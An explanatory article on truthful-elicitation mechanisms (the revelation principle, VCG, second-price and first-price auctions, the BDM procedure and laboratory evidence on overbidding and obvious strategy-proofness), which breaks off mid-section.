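# Mechanisms that make truth-telling optimal: second-price auctions, scoring rules and the Bayesian truth serum

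## What does it mean to elicit private information truthfully?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to choose rules that lead self-interested people with different private information to a good joint outcome. Game theory usually starts from a game and works out how people will play it, whereas mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and looks for a game that would produce it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) recounts that Leonid Hurwicz founded the field in 1960 by describing economic institutions as systems in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into a result. In 1972 he added the question of whether participants would want to send honest messages. Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson received the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for the theory that grew from this work.

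Suppose a seller has one object and asks each buyer what he would pay for it, which she doesn't know. If she gives the object free to whoever names the highest value, every buyer will exaggerate. If she charges the winner whatever he named, a buyer who would pay at most $100 will name less, since winning at $100 leaves him no better off than losing. Nisan uses these two failures to introduce the problem in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*.

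Suppose a researcher running a drug trial asks the subjects which side effects they felt and whether they drank alcohol during the trial, but cannot check the answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives this example and reviews more than 25 mechanisms for such situations. If every subject gets the same fee whatever she writes, nobody gains by lying or by being honest, and a subject who would have to make an effort to remember has a reason not to bother.

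The buyers have private preferences and the trial subjects have private beliefs, and this difference affects how each can be elicited. A buyer's value changes what he wants from the seller, since the object at $60 is a bargain to one buyer and a bad deal to another. The seller can therefore sort buyers by what they would accept at each price, without checking whether their stated values are accurate. But a subject who had headaches likes $10 exactly as much as a subject who had none, so fees can separate the two only if the fees depend on something else connected with the headaches, such as a fact that comes to light later or the answers of other subjects.

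Whether such a fact will come to light depends on the question. A firm that asks for a forecast of next quarter's demand can compare the forecast with the sales figures. A government that asks experts what a policy would do will never see the effects of a policy it rejects, and a police officer who asks a witness about a crime cannot go back and watch it. Lehmann also describes a case in between. A firm asks an analyst for the probability that it will go bankrupt within three months, and promises to pay her for accuracy at the end. The outcome will be known, but a bankrupt firm cannot pay her, so her best strategy is to answer as if bankruptcy were impossible.

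### Types, payments and two kinds of guarantee

A participant's *type* is what she privately knows, which may be a value, a belief or an observation. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and payments. In a *direct* mechanism, the report is a claimed type, such as "it is worth $100 to me", and the participant may claim any type.

Most of the theory assumes that a participant who values outcome *a* at v(a) and pays p has utility v(a) − p, where a negative p means that she receives money. The buyer with a value of $100 gets a utility of 30 if he wins at $70, and 0 if he loses and pays nothing. If a survey subject does not care what the researcher does with her answer, v(a) is 0 for every outcome, so her utility is her fee.

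A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is optimal, and "optimal" can mean two things. We write u(r, s; t) for the utility of a participant who has type t and reports r while the others report s.

- Honesty is a *dominant strategy* if u(t, s; t) ≥ u(r, s; t) for every false report r and every s. Whatever the others do, she cannot do better than tell the truth.
- Honesty is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if E[u(t, T; t)] ≥ E[u(r, T; t)] for every r, where T stands for the others' true types and E for the average over what she believes those types might be. She cannot expect to do better than tell the truth, provided that the others tell it too and that her beliefs about them are the ones the designer had in mind.

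A small example in Myerson's (2007) *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* shows the difference in full. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its owner and either $100 or $20 to a possible buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer are keen to trade, while the $80 seller and the $20 buyer are reluctant. Both report to a mediator.

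If they trade at the midpoint of their reported values whenever the buyer's is higher, a keen seller can gain by lying. If he is honest, he sells at $10 or $50, for an average of $30. If he claims the object is worth $80 to him, he loses the sale to the reluctant buyer but sells to the keen one at $90, for an average of $45.

Myerson fixes this by making bluffing risky. When both sides report that they are keen, they trade at $50. When only one does, they trade with probability 5/6, at the price that just satisfies the reluctant side ($20 for a reluctant buyer, $80 for a reluctant seller). When neither does, they don't trade. Under these rules, the keen seller's expected profits are as follows:

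| Buyer's report | Seller honestly reports $0 | Seller claims $80 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50.00 | $66.67 |
| $20 | $16.67 | $0 |
| Average at even odds | $33.33 | $33.33 |

On average the lie gains nothing, so honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. It is not a dominant strategy, as the first row shows. A seller who knew the buyer's report was $100 would gain $16.67 by lying. He would also lie if he believed the buyer was keen with probability 0.6, since he would then expect $40 from lying and $36.67 from honesty.

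A dominant strategy has neither weakness, since it is the best choice in every row of such a table. The participant does not have to guess what the others know, trust them to be honest or share the designer's probabilities. The second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, gives this stronger guarantee. Designers settle for the weaker one because it is easier to satisfy (the inequality has to hold only on average) and is sometimes the only one available. For Lehmann, the choice depends on whether the designer can verify the report. Payment can make honesty dominant if he can compare the report with the fact itself. If he can compare it only with other people's reports, the best reply depends on what those people do, so honesty is at most an equilibrium.

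### The revelation principle

The *revelation principle* is the theorem that any outcome people reach in an equilibrium of any mechanism is also the outcome of a direct mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium. A designer can therefore consider only mechanisms that elicit honest reports without losing any equilibrium outcome, even though most institutions never ask people to state their types, and the people in them haggle, bluff and hold back. Allan Gibbard proved the first version in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, extended it to Bayesian Nash equilibrium within the decade.

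The proof starts with a mechanism and an equilibrium in which a participant of type t plays some strategy σ(t), which may involve lying. We then add a mediator who asks each participant for her type and plays the equilibrium strategy of the type she reports. If she reports her type truthfully, he does exactly what she would have done herself. If she reports a false type r, he plays σ(r). She could have played σ(r) in the original mechanism, and because σ was an equilibrium, it would not have made her better off. So she has no reason to lie to the mediator.

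*The Revelation Principle* (Goldner 2023) analyses an auction to which the construction applies. Two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the winner pays her own bid. If the rival bids half his value, a bidder with value v who bids b wins with probability 2b and has an expected gain of 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to bid half their values. In the direct version, the bidders state their values, and the auctioneer halves them and uses the results as their bids. The same person wins at the same price, and honesty is now an equilibrium. It is still the weaker kind of equilibrium, because a bidder with a value of 0.8 who learned that her rival had reported 0.6 would report 0.61 and pay 0.305 instead of 0.40.

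Economists use the principle mainly to prove limits. In Myerson's trading example, let q be the probability of trade when only one side is keen, and y the keen side's profit from that trade. The inequality implies that a keen trader stays honest only if q ≤ 25/(50 − y), and if y exceeded $20, the reluctant side would trade at a loss. So q is at most 5/6, and a sale that would have benefited both sides falls through with probability 1/12. By the revelation principle, no voluntary bargaining procedure that treats the two sides alike has an equilibrium that does better.

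The proof doesn't rule out equilibria other than honesty, though, and participants may settle on one whose outcome can be much worse. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites the double auction, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at a price in between. Leininger, Linhart and Radner found infinitely many equilibria in it, some as efficient as private information permits and some with no gains from trade. Maskin's part of the prize-winning work characterised when a designer can ensure that every equilibrium is a good one, which is harder than making honesty one equilibrium among several.

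The direct mechanism may also be impractical to run. Economists mostly use it for calculation and then look for a familiar institution that gives the same result. Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) points out that in auctions with rising prices, a bidder may find it easier to answer "would you like it at this price?" several times than to name an exact value. The mediator has to know the equilibrium he is imitating, since halving the reports is right for two bidders with evenly spread values but wrong for most other auctions. He also has to keep secrets, because in the trading example a single leak is enough to make lying worthwhile.

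### Votes, money and fixed preferences

Without payments, a mechanism can rarely make truth-telling a dominant strategy. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a voting rule can select any of three or more alternatives, and no voter can ever gain by misstating her preferences, then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. With only two alternatives, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. Nisan illustrates the manipulation with a familiar case from elections, in which a voter who prefers *a* to *b* to *c* knows that *a* will lose and so votes for *b*. Payments offer a way round the theorem because its proof assumes that voters might rank the alternatives in any order. Queen Mary University of London's *Mechanisms with Payments* explains that this assumption fails once the outcome includes a sum of money and utility is value minus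 price. Everyone would rather pay less for the same decision, so the designer can rely on that shared preference and charge people for the influence that their reports have.

The online textbook artint.info gives an example of such a charge. Alice, Bob and Cory must choose a day to meet, and the rule is to pick the day with the highest total of stated values.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
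| Alice | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Bob | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Cory | 11 | 7 | 6 |

Tuesday wins with a total value of 19. If Alice understates her value for Tuesday as 2, Wednesday wins with 16 and she gets 10 instead of 8. Charging each person the loss that her participation causes the others removes the gain from lying. Without Alice, Bob and Cory would have met on Monday, which is worth 14 to them. On Tuesday they get 11, so an honest Alice pays 3 and keeps 5. If she lies, they get 6 on Wednesday, so she pays 8 and keeps 2.

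This arithmetic treats Alice's 0, 8 and 10 as fixed. Every result so far relies on this *fixed-utility assumption*, that the designer changes what participants get for their reports but not what they want. Myerson's account of mechanism design also assumes this. The designer takes people's information, preferences and resources as given, and a different mechanism gives the same players a different game. The revelation principle depends on the assumption too, because the mediator's imitation is accurate only to the extent that the person who reports has the same preferences as the person whose strategy he copies.

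People with fixed utility can care about things other than money, but the designer has to know what those things are. Lehmann assumes that respondents care only about their pay. This excludes a policy adviser who hopes to influence the decision, because she has a reason to slant her report that the fee may not outweigh. The adviser's preferences are still fixed, but the designer has left some of them out. Training an AI system, by contrast, can change the utility function itself, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*.

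### Honest reports and true ones

In mechanism design, a report is truthful if it matches what the speaker believes, whether or not that belief is correct. In Lehmann's model, for instance, an agent is truthful if she passes on the signal she received, even though the signal is noisy and may be wrong.

Suppose the police officer's witness saw a blue car under a street lamp that made it look black. She would be honest but wrong to say "black", and she would be lying if she said "blue" to protect a friend who drives a black car, even though the car was blue. A mechanism that worked perfectly would lead her to say "black", because that is what she believes. Honesty and accuracy hardly differ for the buyer with a value of $100, as long as he knows his own mind, because his report is about himself. Honest reports about the world can be far from accurate, and paying for honesty doesn't correct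 them. Asking many witnesses often helps, since independent mistakes tend to cancel when someone combines the answers, but it helps much less if they all saw the car under the same lamp.

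## Why is it optimal to bid one's true value in a second-price auction?

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey proposed this rule in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. He started from the ordinary auction with rising prices, where the bidding stops at about the second-highest value because only one person still wants the object at that price. Lucking-Reiley describes each bidder's dominant strategy in such an auction as bidding until the price reaches the most she would pay and then dropping out. Vickrey designed his rule to get the same result from sealed bids, since governments and firms use them to award building contracts and sell property.

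Let v be what the object is worth to a bidder, b her bid, and m her rivals' highest bid, which she doesn't know. If b is above m, she wins, pays m and gains v − m. If b is below m, she loses and gains 0.

- If m is below v, winning is better than losing. A bid of v wins. Any other bid either wins at the same price or loses and gives up a gain of v − m.
- If m is above v, losing is better. A bid of v loses. Any other bid either loses as well or wins at a price above v, for a loss of m − v.
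- If m equals v, winning and losing are both worth 0, so every bid does equally well.

Bidding v therefore gets the better of the two possible results whatever m is, which makes it a dominant strategy. (A tie that the auctioneer breaks at random gives an average somewhere between the two results, so it cannot do better either.) For a bidder with a value of $100, the gains from three different bids are as follows:

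| Highest rival bid | She bids $70 | She bids $100 | She bids $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| $80 | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| $110 | $0 | $0 | −$10 |
| $130 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the bidder bids $70 against a rival's $80, she loses an object she could have bought for $20 less than it is worth to her. If she bids $120 against a rival's $110, she wins it but pays $10 more than it is worth to her. All three bids do equally well in the first and last rows, so a bidder can make the same mistake many times before it costs her anything. This may be part of why people in laboratory auctions often don't bid their values.

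The proof uses no probabilities and holds whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. Vickrey also pointed out that a second-price auction saves bidders effort, because they need only work out what the object is worth to them. When the winner pays their own bid, bidders also have to study the whole market and guess each other's strategies.

Bidding one's true value is optimal because a bidder's bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. Bidding b is like telling an agent to buy the object at any price up to b, when the seller has already fixed the price at m, the highest competing bid. She cannot change the price, so she wants the agent to buy if m is below her value v and not otherwise, which she can ensure by setting b equal to v.

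Making the price independent of the winner's bid is not enough to make honesty optimal. Vickrey also considered charging the third-highest bid, which the winner doesn't control either, and found that people would then bid more than their values. Suppose a bidder with a value of $100 faces bids of $110 and $60. If she bids $120, she wins and pays $60, gaining $40 that an honest bid would have missed. But if the rival bids are $130 and $110, a bid of $140 wins and she pays $110, losing $10. Her best bid therefore depends on which situation she guesses is more likely. Honesty is dominant only if the price is the lowest bid with which she would still have won, which is the second-highest bid.

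### How far to bid below one's value in a first-price auction

In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so she gains only by bidding less than her value, which economists call *shading*. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* gives the example of someone who would pay at most $100 for a concert ticket. If she knew that the next-highest bid was $70, she would bid $70.01. Because she doesn't know that bid, she has to weigh a lower price against a smaller chance of winning.

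We can work out how much to shade in the simplest case, with n bidders whose values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The case of two bidders, in which each bids half her value, extends to any number. Suppose that every rival bids the fraction k = (n − 1)/n of his value. A bid of b then beats one rival if his value is below b/k, which has probability b/k, and it beats all n − 1 of them with probability (b/k)ⁿ⁻¹. The bidder's expected gain is

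(v − b) · (b/k)ⁿ⁻¹.

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives (n − 1)(v − b) = b, so b = v(n − 1)/n. The fraction (n − 1)/n is the same k that the rivals use, so bidding this way is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Each bidder bids 50% of their value when there are two bidders, 80% when there are five and 90% when there are ten.

A seller might think that the second-price rule gives away the difference between the two highest bids. In this example it costs her nothing on average. The n values divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the highest value averages n/(n + 1) and the second-highest averages (n − 1)/(n + 1). In a second-price auction the seller receives the second-highest value. In a first-price auction she receives the fraction (n − 1)/n of the highest, which averages

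(n − 1)/n × n/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1).

With two bidders the seller expects 1/3 from either auction, and with five bidders 2/3. Bidders in the first-price auction shade their bids just enough to earn the same expected profit as under the second-price rule. The price varies more under the second-price rule, however. Vickrey calculated that with n bidders its variance is 2n/(n − 1) times as large, which is four times with two bidders, so a seller who dislikes risk might prefer the first-price auction.

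The equality in revenue also depends on the bidders being alike. Vickrey worked through a case in which one bidder's value lies anywhere between 0 and 1 and the other's is known to everyone, say 0.8. If the second bidder always made the same bid in a first-price auction, the first would bid just above it whenever that was worthwhile. The second bidder therefore has to vary his bids at random, and in equilibrium they lie between 0.4 and 0.64. If the first bidder's value is 0.9, he bids about 0.62 and sometimes loses to the second bidder, who values the object less. This cannot happen in a second-price auction when both bid their values. The first-price auction earns the seller more when the known value is above about 0.43 and less when it is below.

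### The payments that honesty requires

Myerson (1981) worked out in *Optimal Auction Design* what all auctions must have in common for honest bidding to be optimal. His argument applies whenever a participant's private information is a single number, the most she would pay for the object or service on offer.

Let x(b) be the probability that a participant wins if she reports b, and p(b) her expected payment. Take two possible values, a lower one s and a higher one t. The person with value t must not gain by reporting s, and the person with value s must not gain by reporting t:

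t·x(t) − p(t) ≥ t·x(s) − p(s)

s·x(s) − p(s) ≥ s·x(t) − p(t)

Rearranging the two inequalities gives a lower and an upper limit on how much more the higher report may cost:

s·[x(t) − x(s)] ≤ p(t) − p(s) ≤ t·[x(t) − x(s)].

Since s is smaller than t, both can hold only if x(t) is at least x(s). The chance of winning must therefore never fall as the bid rises. If the seller gave the object to the second-highest bidder, no system of payments could make honesty optimal, because a bidder could lose the object by raising her bid.

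When s and t are very close, the two limits almost coincide. Each small increase in the chance of winning must therefore cost the value at which the increase occurs. Adding up these costs from 0 to b gives the payment:

p(b) = p(0) + b·x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(z) dz.

The constant p(0) is what a bidder with a value of zero pays, and it is usually zero, since she would otherwise stay away. Myerson also proved the converse, that bidding one's true value is optimal if the chance of winning never falls as the bid rises and payments follow the formula.

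Nisarg Shah of the University of Toronto interprets the formula as charging a participant, for each part of what she gets, the lowest value that would have won it. Suppose a bid of at least $50 wins the object with probability 0.4, and a bid of at least $80 wins it for certain. Someone who bids $100 should then pay 0.4 × $50 + 0.6 × $80 = $68. The formula gives the same payment, since the integral up to 100 is 0.4 × 30 + 1 × 20 = 32, and 100 − 32 = 68. Someone who values the object at $60 and bids that amount pays $20 for a 0.4 chance of winning, for an expected gain of $4. If she bid $100 instead, she would pay $68 for an object worth $60 to her.

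The second-price rule follows from the payment formula. If the object goes to the highest bidder and the highest rival bid is fixed at m, then x is 0 for bids below m and 1 for bids above it. For a winning bid b, the integral of x from 0 to b is b − m, so the payment is b − (b − m) = m. This is the only payment rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy when the object has to go to the highest bidder and a person who bids zero pays nothing.

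We can also apply the formula to averages over what the rivals might bid, as Myerson did. With n bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, an honest bidder with value v wins with probability vⁿ⁻¹. The formula gives her an expected payment of vⁿ − vⁿ/n, which is her probability of winning times v(n − 1)/n. So a winner with value v pays v(n − 1)/n on average in a second-price auction, which is what she would have bid in a first-price auction.

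The general result is the *revenue equivalence theorem*. Two auctions earn the same on average if they always give the object to the same person and leave bidders with the lowest possible value equally well off. The theorem covers the first-price auction because, by the revelation principle, that auction has a direct version in which people bid honestly. Unlike the proof for the second-price auction, the theorem requires bidders to have independent values and to be risk neutral, caring only about their average gain.

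A seller who wants more revenue therefore has to change who gets the object. Myerson showed that when bidders' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and the object is worth nothing to the seller, she earns the most on average by running a second-price auction and refusing any bid below $50. With one bidder, this *reserve price* raises her average revenue from $0 to $25. With two bidders, it raises her average revenue from $33.33 to $41.67, although a quarter of the time both values are below $50 and she keeps an object that a bidder wanted. Bidding one's true value remains a dominant strategy because the reserve price acts like one more rival bid.

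If values are not independent, the seller can do even better. In Myerson's example, each of two bidders values the object at either $10 or $100, and each thinks the other has the same value as he does with probability 2/3. The seller charges the highest value reported, so a bidder with a value of $100 is tempted to claim $10. He would then have a one-in-three chance of facing a $10 rival, and in that case an even chance of getting the object for $90 less than its value to him, so lying would gain him $15 on average. To prevent this, the seller makes anyone who reports $10 accept a bet in which he pays her $30 if the other bidder reports $100 and receives $15 if the other reports $10. The bet is worth nothing on average to an honest $10 bidder, who thinks the other probably has a value of $10 too, but it costs a liar $15 on average, which cancels his gain.

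Honesty is then an equilibrium, and the seller collects the object's full value to the bidders. But honesty is not a dominant strategy, because the bet is fair only if the other bidder is honest. Myerson pointed out a second equilibrium in which both bidders always claim to value the object at $10. Peer prediction also uses the correlation between what different people know, but it does so to elicit answers that nobody can check.

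### Paying for the effect on others

Vickrey's idea also works for group decisions. Milgrom (2012) recounts in *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves Mechanisms* that Vickrey analysed bidders who buy or sell a collection of goods, while Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 studied how people decide together on a public project such as a bridge. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism* (VCG) chooses the option with the highest total of stated values and charges each person the amount by which her presence reduces the others' total value, as in the example of Alice, Bob and Cory's meeting.

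Suppose that three neighbours are choosing between two sites, X and Y, for a playground. A values X at 30, B values Y at 20, and C values Y at 25, each more than the other site. Site Y wins by 45 to 30. The payments are as follows:

| | Best total for the others without this person | What the others get from Y | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 (site Y) | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 (site X) | 25 | 5 | 15 |
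| C | 30 (site X) | 20 | 10 | 15 |

A pays nothing because Y would have won without him. B and C each change the decision, and each pays the combined net loss this causes the other two. B pays 5, which is also the lowest value he could have stated for Y to still win, just as the winner of a second-price auction pays the lowest bid that would still have won. If he says 50, he still pays 5, and if he says 4, he loses the site. A could get X by claiming a value above 45, but he would have to pay 45 for something worth 30 to him.

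To prove that honesty is dominant in general, we write W for the highest total that the others could have had without person i. If the group chooses option a, she pays W minus the others' stated total for a. Her utility is therefore

(her true value for a) + (the others' stated total for a) − W.

She cannot influence W. The group chooses the option that maximises her *stated* value plus the others' stated total. If she states her true value, that option also maximises the first two terms of her utility, so no lie can make her better off after paying. The second-price auction is the special case in which the options are the possible owners of one object. The winner pays what the object was worth to the runner-up, who would otherwise have received it.

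The same calculation gives the right prices for several identical objects. Vickrey showed that charging every winner the highest rejected bid, which extends the second-price rule, makes honest bidding optimal if each buyer wants only one object, but not if somebody wants two. Suppose that two objects are for sale. One buyer values a first object at $100 and a second at $60, and another buyer wants just one and values it at $50. If the first buyer bids honestly, he gets both at $50 each and gains $60. If he bids for only one, the other buyer gets the second, the price falls to zero because no bid is rejected, and he gains $100. Under VCG he pays $50 for the pair, because the other buyer would have got an object worth $50 to him if the first buyer had not taken part. The first buyer then gains $110 by taking both, so he has no reason to hide that he wants the second.

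The neighbours' payments come to 15, and they must not get this money back in a way that depends on their reports. Suppose they shared it equally. B could then report that Y was worth 5.01 to him instead of 20. Y would still win and B would still pay 5, but C would pay 24.99 instead of 10, so B's share of the payments would rise from 5 to about 10.

For a market with both buyers and sellers, Vickrey described a public agency that would buy and resell a commodity, setting payments so that it is optimal for everyone to report demand and supply honestly. The agency would run a deficit because it would have to pay sellers more in total than it received from buyers. Vickrey concluded that the scheme would cost far too much public money, and added that it would encourage firms to merge to get better terms.

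### A random price in place of rivals

Bidding one's true value is optimal however the rival bid is determined, so the same method works with no rivals at all. An experimenter can ask a subject to state the most she would pay for a mug and then draw a price at random. If the price is at or below her figure, she buys the mug at that price. Otherwise, she doesn't buy it. The same three cases, with the random price as m, show that stating her true value is a dominant strategy. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak introduced the procedure in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) to measure how much people value things so that they could test theories of choice. Experimental economists call it the BDM procedure.

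Subjects often find these instructions confusing. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting the procedure as a list of simple choices. In his example, the subject considers 2,000 choices between a cheeseburger and an amount of money, from $0.01 to $20 in one-cent steps. The experimenter will draw one of these at random and give her whatever she chose in it, so a false answer can only get her the option she likes less. To save time, she states only the amount at which she would switch from the cheeseburger to the money, which is her value for the cheeseburger, and the experimenter fills in the rest.

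A subject who values the cheeseburger at $8 but says $6 is worse off only if the experimenter draws one of the 200 questions between those two prices. She then gets about $7 on average instead of a cheeseburger worth $8 to her, so her expected loss from lying is 10 cents. If she says $4, there are 400 such questions and the average loss is $2, so her expected loss is 40 cents. Doubling the error quadruples the expected loss, and a small error costs almost nothing. One of the standard scoring rules for probabilities penalises errors in the same way, because the underlying mathematics is the same.

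Healy needs only one assumption about the subject, which he calls monotonicity. It means that she never prefers one random payment to another that gives her something at least as good whichever question comes up. She doesn't have to be risk neutral. The assumption becomes more demanding when the object is itself a gamble. If the subject treats a random draw between gambles as a single gamble and cares only about the final odds, monotonicity implies that she ranks gambles by their average utility, as the standard theory of rational choice assumes. Many people don't rank gambles this way, and Healy warns that the experimenter should not trust the procedure for them.

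### Where the proof needs its premises

The proof that honest bidding is dominant assumes that the bidder knows her value, v, and that v stays the same whatever the highest rival bid, m, turns out to be. Myerson distinguished two reasons why a seller may not know how much a bidder would pay for a painting. The bidder may have private tastes, or she may have private information about whether it is an old master or a copy. If the only uncertainty is about tastes, learning another person's bid gives her no reason to change her own value, but if it is about quality, a low bid from someone well informed suggests that the painting is worth less than she thought.

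Suppose a collector is bidding on a painting that is equally likely to be an original, which she would value at $200, or a copy, which she would value at nothing. Her only rival is a dealer who can tell which it is and could resell the original for $150 or the copy for $20. The dealer knows his own value, so he bids it. If the collector bids her honest estimate of $100, she loses the original to the dealer but wins the copy for $20, for an average loss of $10. If she bids $160, she wins either way, gaining $50 on the original and losing $20 on the copy, for an average gain of $15. She would do better not to bid at all than to bid her estimate. An auction with rising prices would help her, because she could see how long the dealer stays in.

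The proof also holds the other bidders' bids fixed, so it doesn't cover a group that agrees on its bids. Vickrey explicitly assumed there was no collusion. If bidders with values of $100, $80 and $50 are all honest, the first wins and pays $80. If she pays the second to stay away, the price falls to $50 and they have $30 to share. The second has little to gain by breaking the agreement, because she still bids $100 and he would have to pay that much to win. In a first-price auction, she would have to lower her bid to just over $50 to profit from the agreement, and he could then outbid her with $55. VCG is even more vulnerable to collusion. If B and C each claim that site Y is worth 35 to them, Y would still win if either one were left out, so neither has to pay anything, even if Y is really worth only 1 to each.

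For truthful bidding to be optimal, a bidder must also not care who wins if she loses, or how much the winner pays. Suppose a firm would gain $100 from a patent but lose $30 if its main competitor got it. The firm should bid $130 against the competitor and $100 against anyone else, so it has no single value to report. A bidder who dislikes her rival may bid above her value to make him pay more, which costs her nothing as long as he still outbids her.

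For truthful bidding to be optimal, the bid must also affect nothing beyond the sale. Vickrey considered a seller auctioning two identical objects, one after the other, to n bidders who each want one. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bidder with value v should bid only v(n − 2)/(n − 1) in the first auction, even under a second-price rule, because a loser can still win the second object. With three bidders, this is half the bidder's value.

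Finally, truthful bidding is optimal only if the seller charges the genuine second-highest bid. If the seller sees a winning bid of $100 and can invent another of $99, the winner pays almost her own bid, so she should bid below her true value, as in a first-price auction. Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party receive and certify all the bids before the seller sees them, and that the seller show the winner the second-highest bid.

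## Do bidders bid truthfully, and why is the second-price auction uncommon?

In laboratory second-price auctions with sealed bids, most people bid more than the object is worth to them. Experimenters can observe this because they assign the values. A subject assigned a value of $15 earns $4 in cash by winning at a price of $11 and loses $2 by winning at $17.

*Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) compared second-price sealed bids with an ascending clock, on which the price rises in fixed steps and bidders drop out when they no longer want to buy. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in both formats, so theory predicts the same price. Prices averaged about 11% above the prediction with sealed bids, but quickly settled at the predicted level on the clock.

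Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, looked at individual bids. Their subjects were business and economics students at the University of Houston, who competed in groups of five or ten for objects worth between $0 and $28.30 to each of them. After each auction, the experimenters showed everyone all the bids and the values behind them. The bids in the second-price auctions were as follows:

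| | Above value | Within 5 cents of value | Below value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bidders | 67.2% | 27.0% | 5.7% |
| Ten bidders | 57.9% | 32.5% | 9.6% |

The students responded to the price rule. As theory predicts, about 90% of bids were below value when winners paid their own bids, and more than 80% were above value when winners paid the third-highest bid. In the second-price auctions, students bid about $1 above their values on average, whether the value was high or low.

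Kagel and Levin thought that students overbid because it didn't naturally occur to them to ask what they would gain from the extra auctions they would win by bidding higher. Experience also taught them little. With five bidders, the winner lost money in only a quarter of auctions, so each student lost money in about one auction in twenty. Otherwise, bidding too high either made no difference or seemed to work. Only 2 of 21 students bid exactly their values in at least the last five auctions of a series.

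Enjoyment of winning can't easily explain the overbidding, because people should enjoy winning a clock auction too, and they stopped overbidding in those after a few rounds. Someone who wins a clock auction at a price above her value always loses money, so she notices the mistake at once.

If all bidders overbid by the same amount, the one with the highest value still wins. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions*, a reanalysis of the 1993 data, found that overbidding stayed equally common as the sessions went on but became more uniform, and the bidder with the highest value won more often.

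People make similar mistakes even when they have no rival bidders. In 2014, Timothy Cason and Charles Plott gave subjects a card that they could exchange for $2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it, using the random-price procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The best answer is $2. Fewer than a fifth answered close to that on their first try, and many seemed to believe that they would receive the price they named, as in a first-price auction.

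Such confusion can look like an unusual preference. People often demand more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it, and many economists concluded that owning an object makes people value it more. *When a risky prospect is valued more than its best possible outcome* cites work by Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) that attributes the gap between the two prices to confusion about the procedure. An incentive-compatible rule therefore reveals a person's value only if she understands that honesty is best for her.

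Some people misreport their preferences even when the stakes are higher. Medical graduates in the United States rank the hospitals where they want to train, and the matching procedure makes honest ranking a dominant strategy for them. Alex Rees-Jones found in 2018 that some still misreport their preferences.

### Obvious strategy-proofness

Economists call a mechanism *strategy-proof* if honesty is a dominant strategy. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter condition to explain why people find some of these mechanisms easier than others. The condition compares honesty with each alternative strategy from the first point where the two require different actions. Honesty is *obviously dominant* if, in every comparison, its worst possible result from that point is at least as good as the alternative's best. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if honesty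 is obviously dominant for every participant.

For a bidder with a value of $100, the comparisons are as follows:

| Decision | Worst result of honesty | Best result of deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid: $100 or $120 | $0 | $100 |
| Clock at $60: stay or leave | $0 | $0 |
| Clock just above $100: leave or stay | $0 | less than $0 |

The sealed-bid second-price auction fails the test. A bidder who values the item at $100 and bids that amount may lose and get nothing, while if she bids $120 she may win for free because her rivals all bid zero. This comparison is unfair, because a bid of $100 would also have won for free against those rivals. But to see that, she has to compare her two options against each possible set of rival bids.

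In the ascending clock auction, she can skip this step. At $60, leaving gives her nothing, and if she stays, she can still leave before the price exceeds her value. Above $100, leaving gives her nothing and winning would cost her money. Li proved that honesty is obviously dominant exactly when a person who cannot reason case by case could still recognise it as dominant. In a later survey, *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), he notes that, within a certain class of auctions, only the ascending auction has this property.

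Li also ran an experiment in which people played honestly more often in a clock auction than with sealed bids. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* that about half of the sealed bids were honest and about 40% were too high. Using figures from Li's experiment and a later replication, they estimate that the average error was 9.3% of the average value with sealed bids and 3.5% in the clock auction.

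### What makes the clock easier

In a clock auction, unlike a sealed-bid auction, bidders watch a price rise, decide as it rises, and usually see how many rivals remain. Of these differences, only deciding as the price rises makes honesty obviously dominant. *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions* summarises an experiment in which Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated the effects of these differences. They reused Li's instructions and values with groups of four in Berlin and added formats between his sealed-bid and clock auctions.

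In one of the new formats, bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock on which each bid served as an automatic exit price. They could do nothing while it ran, so strategically this was still a sealed-bid auction. In another, they made live decisions on a clock that didn't show when rivals left. After the first three rounds or so, each change accounted for the following share of the improvement from sealed bids to the ordinary clock:

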